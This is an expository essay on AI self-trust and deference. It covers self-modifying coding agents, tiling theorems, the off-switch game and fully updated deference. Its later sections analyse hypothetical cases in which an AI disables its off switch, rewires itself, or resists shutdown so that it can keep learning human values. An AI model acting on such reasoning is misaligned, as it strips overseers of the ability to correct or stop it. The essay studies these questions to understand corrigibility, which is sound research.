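Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor comes to expect no predictable change in its own opinions. In the limit, its probability today equals its estimate of the probability it will have later. They also prove a stronger result. Let Aₙ be a sentence that a fast program can write down for each day n, and let tₙ be a threshold. Write L(Aₙ) for the probability that the inductor will give Aₙ on some later day f(n), and Eₙ for its estimates on day n. The self-trust theorem is

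Eₙ[1(Aₙ) × I(L(Aₙ) > tₙ)] ≳ tₙ × Eₙ[I(L(Aₙ) > tₙ)].

Here 1(Aₙ) is 1 if Aₙ is true and 0 otherwise. The function I is 0 when L(Aₙ) is at or below tₙ and rises gradually to 1 over a narrow range above it. The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that goes to 0 as n grows". Roughly, conditional on later giving a claim a probability above 95%, the inductor now gives it a probability of at least 95%. The condition has the same form as total trust, applied to probabilities of sentences.

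The switch is gradual because a sharp threshold would fail on sentences like G. Let Aₙ be "my probability for this sentence on day f(n) will be below 0.5". If the later probability is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so today's inductor should give it a probability of 0 on that supposition. A rule with a sharp threshold would instead require a probability of at least 0.5. The gradual switch lets the inductor trust its later self and still correct its later probabilities for sentences like these.

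### A guarantee without a date

Suppose the controller is a logical inductor whose later self will give the update either a 0.9 or a 0.3 probability of being good, with equal chances. If the self-trust theorem held without error, waiting would be worth at least 4, as in the earlier example. Let η be the error on the day of the decision. This error can reduce the chance of ending up with a good update by η. A good update is worth 20 more than a faulty one, so waiting is worth at least 4 − 20η. This lower bound exceeds the 2 from installing at once only if η is below 0.1.

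The theorem guarantees that the error will eventually fall below 0.1 and stay there, but not by which day. The sequence would still be a logical inductor if its prices for the first million days were arbitrary, and any one decision could fall among those days. The theorem also concerns infinite sequences of similar sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues say that for a single sentence on a single day, it is hard to tell whether the inductor has learned the relevant pattern yet.

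They also prove that no program can calculate, for every theorem and every level of confidence, a day after which the inductor will always be that confident. The price of a sentence that isn't a theorem eventually stays below some value less than $1, so such a program could be used to decide mechanically whether any sentence is a theorem, which is known to be impossible. Useful deadlines may still exist for particular kinds of sentences, but the general theory can't provide them.

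Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes computing power and doesn't choose which questions to compute. The self-trust theorem also assumes that the later probabilities come from the same program. A controller that may rewrite its program overnight needs further reasons to expect that it will still be a logical inductor in the morning.

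### Systems that test their changes

Engineers who build self-improving software have mostly replaced proofs with tests. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code. Each edit produces a new agent, which the system scores on a set of programming problems and adds to an archive. The system then picks an agent from the archive to make the next edit to itself. Because editing its own code is a programming task, the paper treats higher scores as a sign that an agent has also become better at improving itself.

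The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) is similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), but has the best agent so far make the next change, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the DGM's score rose from 20% to 50% on part of SWE-bench, a test that uses problems from real software projects. SICA's score rose from 17% to 53% on a different part.

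Scores like these measure what an agent can do now, but an agent that hands over to a successor needs to know what the successor's own successors will do. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) measured how well current scores predict the performance of later generations. After each run, they found the best score among the descendants of each agent that had any, excluding the agent's own score. They then correlated these best scores with the measure the method had used to choose which agents to develop further.

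DGM and SICA used the agent's own score as this measure. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) instead pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose one agent solves 5 of 10 problems and its descendants solve 10 of 50, while another solves 3 of 10 and its descendants solve 30 of 50. Their pooled rates are 25% and 55%, so HGM is more likely to develop the second agent. Wang and colleagues excluded the branch with the best descendant from HGM's prediction to keep the comparison fair.

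| | SICA | DGM | HGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with best descendant, 60 SWE-bench problems | 0.444 | 0.285 | 0.778 |
| Correlation with best descendant, Polyglot | 0.274 | 0.383 | 0.626 |
| Final score, 60 SWE-bench problems (start: 40.0%) | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Final score, Polyglot (start: 20.3%) | 25.4% | 27.1% | 30.5% |
| Processor hours, 60 SWE-bench problems | Did not finish | 1,231 | 517 |
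| Processor hours, Polyglot | 572 | 2,385 | 347 |

Polyglot is a second set of programming problems. The correlations give more weight to predictions based on more test results. A correlation of 0.285 means that in a straight-line forecast, an agent's own score accounts for about 8% of the variation in how well its best descendant does, while HGM's 0.778 corresponds to about 61%. Without the weighting, HGM's lead on the SWE-bench problems is much smaller, at 0.512 against 0.444 for SICA and 0.406 for DGM. Each figure also comes from the family tree that its own method produced, so the methods were predicting the performance of different descendants.

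The final scores are also close, with HGM solving two more of the 60 problems than DGM. A larger run, on all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, gives better evidence that the gains are real. HGM raised its agent's score there from 53.2% to 61.4%, and from 34.8% to 40.1% on unseen problems from a related set. Later systems do better, and *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* lists one from 2026 that reached 78.3% on the 60 problems with a different language model.

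Wang and colleagues use a theorem to connect their method to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. If a system knew exactly how good the best agent in each line of descent would be, it could make the same choices as a Gödel machine without proofs of its own. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's performance counts, that the system can repeat any test under the same conditions, that each rewrite uses one unit of a known budget, and that the Gödel machine's proofs use none of it.

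Repeatable tests make it possible to learn about successors by trying them. HGM can create a bad agent in a sandbox, test it and go back to an older one if it fails. A controller that installs a faulty update on live equipment loses 10 and can't go back. If it can test successors in isolation first, it can use the same kind of evidence as HGM to decide whether to hand over, provided that successors behave the same way on the live equipment. The HGM experiments changed only the code and instructions around a fixed language model, so they don't show how well the method would predict the effects of changing the model itself.

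### Improvements that destroy the ability to learn

An agent that replaces proof with experience must keep its ability to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) show in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* that an agent can lose this ability through a series of changes that each raise its utility. Their agent makes a change only if it can prove that the change brings an immediate gain, so it can lose the ability to learn even when all its proofs are correct.

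Learning theory guarantees that, with enough examples, a learner will do nearly as well on new cases as the best rule available to it, whatever the source of the examples. The guarantee holds only if the learner's capacity, the range of patterns its rules can fit, is limited. One standard measure of capacity is the largest number of cases that the rules can sort into two groups in every possible way. A learner with unlimited capacity can fit any past record perfectly, even pure noise, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will predict the next case correctly.

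Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that a self-modifying agent keeps the guarantee if and only if a single limit covers the capacity of every version of itself that it could reach. Suppose the agent values a better fit to its data, puts even a slight value on extra capacity, and can always add a little more. Each addition then passes the agent's test, so its capacity grows without limit and the guarantee fails. The same can happen to an agent that doesn't value capacity if nothing stops it from adding more.

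They propose a rule with two gates. A new version must stay under a capacity limit fixed in advance and beat the old one on separate validation data by a margin large enough to rule out luck. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error rate. In their simulations, the agent with two gates accepted a few early changes and stopped, while agents without them kept changing and did worse on new data.

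The required margin can be large. For a capacity limit of 10 and a 5% chance of failure, and leaving out a constant factor, the formula requires an improvement of about 7 percentage points with 10,000 validation examples. With only 60 examples, it requires about 93 points, which almost no change could achieve. Because the rule has to work for every possible source of data, it will reject many changes that would have helped. An agent that loses the guarantee may still succeed on the data it meets. The theorem assumes that all examples come independently from one unchanging source, which may not be true for an agent whose rewrites change the situations it gets into.

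The controller's estimate of its later self can fail in the same way. The controller has a record of 50 tests, 5 of them misread. If it can add unlimited special rules to its model, it can explain each mistake by the test's date or wording, until the model fits all 50 results and predicts no further errors. Suppose that waiting, compared with acting at once, gains 1 if the later self reads the next test correctly and loses 99 if it misreads it. Using the fitted model, the controller expects to gain 1 by waiting. But if its later self still misreads one test in ten, waiting loses 9 on average.

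## Agents that know how they will choose but not what

Besides having a record of past tests as evidence about its later self, an agent that leaves its program alone also knows the rule that self will follow. Suppose the rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility. The agent may not know which action that will be, but knowing the rule might by itself give it enough reason not to interfere.

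Demski and colleagues set out to prove this. In their terms, an agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to change what that self will do, even when it can. A design tiles if agents of that design always trust their later selves. Their theorems, which they present as sketches, cover agents that maximise expected utility, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise.

The controller can interfere by wiring its installer to the test, which is worth 6. If it is certain that its later self will act correctly, waiting with an unchanged program is also worth 6, so it is indifferent between the two. If it has any doubt, it prefers the wiring, which carries no penalty.

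### Choosing without updating

Some agents that maximise expected utility want to rewrite themselves even though they expect to make no mistakes. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor called Omega flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. But an agent that conditionalises on heads sees that paying would only lose it $10, so it refuses. It would therefore like to rewrite itself before the flip so that it pays.

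Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes the conflict. The agent chooses the response to its observation that it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, judged by its prior, the probabilities it had before observing anything. It pays after heads, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time. After observation o, the agent takes the action a that maximizes E(u | π(o) = a), its expected utility under the prior given that its policy π maps o to a. Dai later found that such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it twice chooses between pressing a red and a green button, and someone erases its memory of the first press before the second. It still knows which press it is making. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability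 q to its other press being green, pressing green has an expected payoff of $10q and pressing red $5(1 − q), so it presses red when q is below one third. Dai's second version, UDT 1.1, compares whole policies and presses green twice.

### Why the theorem for whole policies is too easy

Any policy that includes a self-modifying action has a counterpart that produces the same outward behaviour but modifies nothing. For the policy of wiring the installer, the counterpart is to leave the wiring alone and install after a good result. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that utility depends only on outward behaviour. The two policies then have equal utility, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers the one that modifies the agent.

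That is the entire proof. It doesn't rely on trust, because one calculation fixes all the agent's choices and leaves no later decision to trust. But no real agent could do this calculation, because with two possible responses to each version of the 20-answer test report, the number of policies has more than 300,000 digits.

UDT 1.0 makes each choice only when it comes up. The first theorem about it assumes that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's responses is also at least as good when the agent considers it separately. Demski and colleagues call this "bold and unjustifiable", since the agent then trusts its decisions only because it has assumed they are good.

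### Trusting one choice at a time

Their Theorem 3 uses narrower assumptions. Let o be today's observation and o′ a later one.

- V(a) is the expected utility of taking action a today.
- V′(b) is the expected utility of taking action b after o′.
- V(a, b) is the expected utility of doing both.

Here a stands only for actions that leave the program unchanged. The later action can be described in two ways, as b* or as b⁺. The action b* is the best one after o′ considered separately, with the highest V′(b), while b⁺ is the later action in the pair with the highest V(a, b). The agent may not have worked out which actions these are. Quotation marks, as in V(a, "b*"), mean that the agent supposes only that its later self will take whichever action fits the description.

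The assumptions are:

- Limited Self-Modification: each self-modifying action m forces exactly one response, b_m, after one other observation o′. The forced response can't itself modify the agent.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: V(m) = V(m̂, b_m), where m̂ looks the same as m from outside but changes nothing in the program.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: maxₐ V(a, "b⁺") ≥ max_b maxₐ V(a, b). Expecting the later self to take its half of the best pair, whatever that is, is at least as good as naming the best pair now. ("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that gives the maximum.)
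- Action Coordination: P(b* = b⁺) = 1. The agent is certain that the later action that is best separately also belongs to the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: P(π(o′) = b*) = 1. The agent is certain that its later self will follow UDT 1.0.

The proof compares an arbitrary self-modifying action m with the best action that leaves the program alone.

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| V(m) = V(m̂, b_m) | Fine-Grained Fairness |
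| ≤ maxₐ V(a, b_m) | m̂ is one of the actions a |
| ≤ max_b maxₐ V(a, b) | b_m is one of the actions b |
| ≤ maxₐ V(a, "b⁺") | Faith in Joint Argmax |
| = maxₐ V(a, "b*") | Action Coordination |
| = maxₐ V(a) | Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

For the controller, m is the wiring, m̂ is waiting, o′ is a good test result and b_m is installing the update. Every line of the table comes to 6, so the wiring is no better than waiting.

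The button game shows what happens without the assumptions. Suppose that at the first press the agent can also wire its second press to green, which makes pressing green now worth $10. If q is 0.2, red is the better first press considered separately, although green belongs to the best pair, so Action Coordination fails. The agent would rather wire its second press than settle for the $4 it expects from red. If q is 0.8, green is the better first press, but it is worth only $8 without the wiring, so the agent still prefers to wire. It is willing to leave its second press unwired only if it is certain that the press will be green.

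### Faith in one's own maximising

An appendix to the same work proves a variant of the theorem from a simpler assumption, Faith in Argmax:

V′("b*") ≥ max_b V′(b).

The agent expects at least as much from whichever action it will pick by maximising as from the best action it could name now. This must also hold when the agent supposes that it has taken a particular action today. The variant needs a stronger coordination assumption, that learning today's action never changes which later action is best. The button game violates this assumption even for an agent that is certain to press green twice, because if one press were red, the other should be red too. The joint form allows for such cases.

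Both forms hold for an agent that has finished its calculations, since the action with the highest value achieves the highest value, but they can fail for an agent that is unsure which action that is. Suppose the controller is certain its later self will maximise, but only 90% sure that this means installing after a good result. Suppose also that learning which action its maximising picks would tell it nothing new about the update. It values installing after a good result at 6 and leaving the controller alone at 0, so it values "whatever I pick" at 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. This is 0.6 less than the value of installing after a good result, so Faith in Argmax fails and the controller prefers the wiring.

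Demski and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Suppose a player has 30 legal moves, and if she looked at each one, she would give the best a 70% chance of winning. The assumption requires her to expect, before looking, at least a 70% chance from whatever move she ends up playing. If she expects only 65%, she doesn't trust herself to choose the best move. The theorem requires the agent to know what its later action will be worth, though not which action it will be, and working out the worth can take just as much work as predicting the action.

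An agent can also satisfy the assumption by overestimating its later self, because the inequality sets no upper limit. Tiling is therefore weak evidence that an agent should defer. In the procrastination paradox, an agent that is always certain it will press the button later assigns a value of 1 both to waiting and to wiring itself to press at the next step. It therefore has no wish to change its program and never presses the button.

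The theorem's formulas place one expectation inside another, so the agent needs a consistent way to reason about its own probabilities, such as Christiano's probabilistic logic. The theorem is also limited to modifications that change only one response each, while a rewrite of the updating rule could change almost all of them. Demski and colleagues expect they can relax this limit but not remove it. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was good, because it never sees all the consequences.

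### How far this resembles Good's theorem

Good's inequality also compares choosing later with choosing now. Good derives the advantage of waiting by adding up the best entry in each column of a table like the one for the controller's test.

The Faith in Argmax assumption concerns a single column. The agent can name an entry now or let its later self pick one by maximising. If both selves know all the values, they pick the same entry, so neither option is better. The assumption therefore corresponds to a premise of Good's theorem, that the present self is certain its later self will choose well. The later self in Theorem 3 maximises with the same prior, so it gains nothing by thinking longer, and the theorem has no counterpart to the controller's night of analysis.

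An agent that doesn't update can still benefit from information, because it can plan a different response to each observation. In Good's setting it makes the same choices as an agent that updates. After a good test result, the updating controller compares 10 for installing with 0 for not installing. The updateless controller still counts the 0.4 probability that the test would have shown a faulty update, so it multiplies both values by 0.6 and compares 6 with 0. Multiplying both by the same probability doesn't change which act is best.

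The two differ when the agent's response to one finding affects what happens after another. In counterfactual mugging, an updating agent that has to decide before it sees the coin agrees to pay if the coin lands heads, and expects to gain $45. If it sees the coin first, it refuses to pay and gets nothing, so the free look costs it $45 in expectation. UDT 1.1 can always choose a policy that ignores what it sees, so a free look can't hurt it unless looking itself changes the payoffs.

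Demski and colleagues use a variant to show that an updateless agent should sometimes act as if it had updated on evidence. In this variant, Omega uses a coin of unknown bias and first shows the agent some practice flips. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after those particular flips, the agent should estimate the chance of heads from them and pay if the estimate is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay.

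### A logical inductor's trust in its own choices

An earlier tiling theorem concerns an agent that estimates its utility by logical induction. A known program computes that utility from the infinite sequence of the agent's actions. Each day the agent takes action 0 or 1, whichever has the higher estimate. For any fixed number of days, the agent eventually expects at least as much utility from making its own future choices as from following a list of actions generated by any fast program. Later choices affect total utility less and less, so the theorem rescales utility to keep the comparison meaningful.

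The main assumption is close to Faith in Argmax. The agent has to expect as much from "whatever I do today" as from the specific action it will take, even if it supposes that its last few actions were different. Some environments violate this. For example, an environment might predict which of two actions the agent will take, then give a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for the other. The agent expects 0 from whatever it does, but it can't tell which action will get 0, so it estimates one half for each specific action. If the environment would keep predicting the old program's action after a rewrite, the agent has good reason to rewrite itself.

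For the first day, the proof uses the agent's rule of choice, under which the agent picks an action whose estimate is at least as high as that of the action on the list. For each later day, the agent considers what its later self would estimate after following the list up to then. This step relies on the inductor's property that its estimate today equals its estimate today of its later estimate. At each stage, the proof must also replace "the action on the list" with an actual 0 or 1.

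This last step fails if the rival program takes input from its environment or depends on the inductor's later prices, because the agent then can't compute the program's actions in advance. The theorem therefore covers only rivals that the agent can simulate, which excludes a smarter successor.

The proof also fails over long periods. The assumption has to hold for every possible sequence of recent actions, of which there are 1,024 for 10 days and more than a million for 20. If the period keeps growing, the number of cases may grow faster than the agent learns to handle them. The agent can then be sure that a long plan would succeed if carried out, and still not start it, because it doesn't trust itself at every step.

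The theorem does not cover Omega either, because it assumes that utility depends only on what the agent actually does. Another difficulty in combining logical induction with UDT is that UDT acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything.

### Agents that predict their own actions

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that optimises only its next action and predicts its later ones from a model of itself. By its own estimates, the action it picks is at least as good as the average of the actions it predicted. The self-model learns from each chosen action and gradually comes to predict such improvements.

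The proof that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI requires the self-model to include the agent's own policy among its candidates. Catt and colleagues left open how to arrange this, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* does it with reflective oracles. The proof also needs a condition on actions the agent doesn't take. It concerns the agent's shortfall, which is the gap between the best achievable value and the agent's own. On average, the shortfall after the worst possible next action can exceed the shortfall after the action the agent takes by only a limited factor, about 11% when the discount factor is 0.9. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds except in exotic cases.

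Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that this "essentially assumes the conclusion". In his example, an agent on an island is an excellent swimmer and wants to reach another island, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose reaching the other island is worth 10, staying 0 and drowning −100. If the agent's self-model gives a 90% chance that it would swim, jumping in is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so it stays. In the water it would certainly swim, since 10 is more than −100. But because it never jumps, it never gets the evidence that would correct its self-model.

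AIXI would jump, because its formula takes the maximum at every step. Meulemans and colleagues define agents in between, which take the maximum over a fixed number of steps and use a self-model after that. Suppose the crossing takes ten strokes, and the self-model gives a 99% chance of making each stroke and a 1% chance of sinking. A one-step planner relies on the self-model for all ten strokes, so it expects to arrive with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904. Jumping is worthwhile only above 0.909, so it stays. A two-step planner assumes it will make the first stroke, so it expects to arrive with probability 0.99⁹, or 0.914, and jumps. Its self-model can then learn to predict two-step planning, so the agent looks further ahead when it plans two more steps on top of that. Under additional assumptions, such agents converge to planning without limit.

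Whether the two-step planner is right depends on where the 1% comes from. If the agent hasn't learned what it will do, taking the maximum corrects a mistake. If radiation really flips a bit in one stroke out of a hundred, the one-step planner was right to stay. Wyeth prefers one-step planning because it doesn't assume that the agent will control all its later actions.

His own agent uses a reflective oracle and a single model for both its actions and its observations. He tried to prove that the agent plans almost optimally if it starts out nearly certain of how its environment works and that it will keep choosing by its own rule. He has since marked the proof as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take, and he doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

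A variation on the island example shows the difficulty. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that it follows a careful policy that never jumps. It assigns the other 0.1% to an erratic policy that jumps half the time and sinks in half of those jumps. If the agent supposes that it has jumped, it must conclude that it is erratic, so jumping is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. The agent therefore stays, as it would under the careful policy, and its confidence that it is careful does not raise the value it assigns to jumping.

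Theorem 3 avoids this problem by requiring the agent to be certain that its later self will maximise. When the agent supposes that it has jumped, a probability of 99.9% can fall to 0, but a probability of 1 stays at 1, provided the agent gave jumping some chance.

### Learning in place of certainty

An unsigned manuscript from 2026, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to replace the certainty in Theorem 3 with learning. It first lets Faith in Joint Argmax fail by an amount ε. The rest of the proof still holds with ε added once, so V(m) ≤ maxₐ V(a) + ε. For the controller that valued its own choice at 5.4, ε is 0.6, so it would give up as much as 0.6 in value for the wiring. Doubts about Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure add further errors.

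The agent then faces the same kind of decision repeatedly. Competing hypotheses give recommended pairs of actions and predicted payoffs, and the agent tests the predictions. The manuscript's main theorem is that, under certain conditions, the agent's preference for modifying itself goes to zero on average over time. One condition is that today's action carries no information about the later one. Another is that one of today's actions is best whatever the later action is.

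The proof has a gap. It requires the errors to become small on the supposition of each action the agent might take today, but the lemma used to show this applies only to suppositions whose probability stays above zero in the long run. In the proof, the agent also settles on a single action, so the probability of every other action goes to zero and the lemma doesn't cover those actions. They are the ones that caused the trouble on the island. A weaker version of the conditions, which drops the one about information, relies on the same lemma.

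Even if this theorem had a sound proof, the agent's average error could go to zero while the agent still sometimes wanted to rewrite itself. This is a problem because it takes only one rewrite to make a permanent change. Suppose the agent has an error of 0.6 on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and none on other days. After a million days the average is about 0.000004, but the agent has wanted to rewrite itself seven times.

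The manuscript's other approach avoids the gap by having the agent commit to exploring. The agent tries every pair of actions infinitely often, though on a shrinking share of days, and measures what each pair is worth. In the island example, it would jump in and find out that it swims. The agent never has to carry out a self-modification, because Fine-Grained Fairness lets it learn what the modification is worth by imitating it and then taking the response that the modification would have forced.

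This route depends on each pair's average payoff staying the same and on the agent surviving its experiments. To try everything, the controller has to install even updates that the test has shown to be faulty, losing 10 each time. If one of them permanently disabled the controller, there would be no further trials to learn from.

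## Letting a human decide

The controller could avoid paying for its experiments by asking a person who already knows whether the update is good. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this choice with a robot that wants to maximise a human's utility but isn't sure what it is. The robot has an action in mind, which would give her utility U. She knows U, but she can't write down her whole utility function for the robot to read. The robot moves first and has three options:

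- It can act at once, which yields U. Disabling its off switch counts as acting at once.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

For the controller, the action is installing the update, so U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Installing it immediately has an expected value of 2.

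### The robot's reason to wait

Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets the action go ahead when its utility is U. The robot's incentive to defer to her is the value of deferring minus the value of its best other option:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

A rational human lets the action go ahead if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so deferring yields max(U, 0). This is never less than U and never less than 0, so its average can't be less than either option's average:

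E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Δ is therefore never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks the action could help but could also do harm. For the controller, deferring to a perfect human is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so Δ is 4.

This is Good's theorem with the human's answer as the finding. In the table, the better entry is acting in the "go ahead" column and doing nothing in the "switch off" column. The human picks the entry here, whereas the agent picks it in Good's version, but this makes no difference as long as she picks the one the robot would have picked on hearing her answer.

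Her answer has to depend on U. If lightning switched the controller off half the time, whatever the update was like, waiting would be worth 1, and the controller would do better to install at once. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) illustrates a related distinction, between conditional and unconditional preferences, with Thorstad's dog, which wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when asked. Similarly, the controller prefers to install the update, but if a perfect human has refused, installing is worth −10.

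### Humans who err or don't know enough

Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability e. Deferring is then worth 6 − 10e, the same as waiting for a later self that misreads the test with probability e, so the controller should defer if e is below 0.4.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who errs less often when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

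Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′(U) is the rate at which her probability of approving rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's own best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if her decision to overrule it were unrelated to U. The first is what it gains because she is more likely to approve when U is higher. This gain shrinks as the robot becomes more certain about U, so a confident robot won't defer to an unreliable human. Sometimes people would want that. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

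Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that ignores good evidence about U is less useful. But the robot needs to represent its uncertainty. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a robot with only a single best prediction of an erring human's utility has no guaranteed reason to stay under her supervision. They also show that some apparent errors aren't mistakes, because a person forced to choose between two things she can't compare may choose differently the next day. The robot will take this for irrationality.

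A perfectly rational human may also lack information the robot has. In an example by Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a human wants to delete some files. Only she knows which version of the operating system she is running, and only the robot knows which kind of code it has. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code pays as follows:

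| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, she refuses on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and approves on version 2.0, where it is 2. Always asking is therefore worth 1. The robot does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. That policy is worth (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4. If the robot could tell her everything it had observed, it could safely leave every decision to her. However, letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the robot defer less often than if they exchanged none.

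### Neth's two objections

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) disputes the claim that uncertainty about human preferences ensures deference. He argues that this holds only if the agent maximises expected utility, is certain that it will conditionalise, and has perfect access to what people want. His first objection is that without the first two conditions, the agent may not value learning about people's preferences.

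An agent that follows Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory gives extra weight to bad outcomes. It starts from the worst possible payoff and adds each step up to the next better payoff, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose this function squares the probability, and the human errs 30% of the time. If the controller hears her answer, it will install the update after an approval, since the update is then 78% likely to be good, and leave things alone after a refusal. This plan yields +10 with probability 0.42, −10 with probability 0.12 and 0 otherwise. Its risk-weighted value is −10 + 10 × 0.88² + 10 × 0.42², or about −0.5. Leaving the controller alone without asking is worth 0, so the agent refuses to hear a free answer. An expected-utility maximiser would value the same plan at 3.

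This agent errs on the safe side by doing nothing, but Neth argues that its designers have lost the guarantee that it will defer. They may have good reasons to build it anyway, since many people are risk-averse and might want machines that act for them to be risk-averse too. Agents with imprecise probabilities can also turn down information.

The second premise fails for most agents that understand their own limits. Exact conditionalising is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient solution, and even approximating it is NP-hard. An agent that recognises this will give some probability to updating wrongly. However small that probability is, there is some possible decision in which the agent should expect free information to leave it worse off.

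Neth's second objection keeps all of Good's assumptions about the agent but drops the assumption of perfect access. In his example, an assistant, Rob, can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's utility to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because there is a 90% chance that she wants the hotel, and if she does, it is worth 45 on average.

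Now suppose her answer is misleading with probability ε. The line may be noisy, or she may be lying or deceiving herself. Rob then books a hotel she wants with probability 0.9 × (1 − ε) and one she doesn't want, worth −5 on average, with probability 0.1 × ε. Asking and obeying is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

This falls below 40 when ε exceeds about 1.2%. At 2% it is 39.68, so Rob books without asking.

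Good's theorem still holds, because it is about learning Alice's answer, not deferring to it. If Rob could hear her answer and then do as he liked, hearing it would be worth 40, no less than booking at once. At an error rate of 2%, he would book even if she refused. He would think her refusal about 84% likely to be correct, but a hotel she doesn't want loses only 5 on average, while one she does want is worth 45, so booking would still be worth about 2.8.

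One reply is that Rob is right to ignore an unreliable answer. Neth agrees that ignoring it looks reasonable if Rob's initial probabilities are reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, and specifying the right initial probabilities over those preferences may be just as hard.

The controller tolerates far more error than Rob because it gains more from a correct answer. The break-even rule used for a later self gives an error limit of 4/10 for the controller and 0.5/41 for Rob. Neth's objection therefore applies when the agent is confident, and doesn't affect most everyday deference. He thinks that is enough to worry about, because a confident agent might make an irreversible change, and people often send misleading signals about what they want.

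### When there is nothing left to learn

An agent that keeps learning about people will become more confident, so it has less to gain from asking them and can tolerate less human error. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes the consequence. Suppose an AI has narrowed down its true goal to two candidates, each with probability 1/2. An outcome designed for one is worth 10 under that goal and 0 under the other, and a compromise is worth 5 either way. If the humans switch the AI off, they will achieve 6 under whichever goal is correct. Shutting down then beats any outcome the AI could aim for now, even though the humans are much worse at optimising. But the AI can do better still by preventing the shutdown, studying the humans until it knows which goal is right, and then pursuing that goal for 10.

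The AI can resist before it has finished learning, because foreseeing that it will learn is enough to make it prefer to stay on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their conclusion. In their game, the human's use of the switch is the only source of information about U. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn from those and then decide. If the controller could run its own perfect test after disconnecting the human, that plan would be worth 6, against 6 − 10e for deferring, so any human error would make disconnecting the better plan.

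Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) published an exchange on this between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch game paper. Russell replies that staying on to observe is itself an action. It might use scarce resources or block the train tracks, so unless the AI is sure that doing so is harmless, it has a reason to ask first. He adds that the AI could become certain of a very bad goal only if its designers had given the right one a probability of zero.

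Yudkowsky answers that the AI stops learning when it expects no more evidence worth having, which can happen long before it is certain. If its rule for learning human values is wrong, it will then pursue the wrong values and won't let anyone correct the rule. If the rule is right, the AI needs no off switch, but nobody has made the AI correctable. According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement is over whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing can correct.

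Russell's first reply depends on the answer too. The AI has no reason to ask whether it may stay on unless a refusal would give it information it doesn't expect to get anyway. If its model implies that it will soon know the humans' goal better than they can express it, the AI would interpret a refusal as a mistake.

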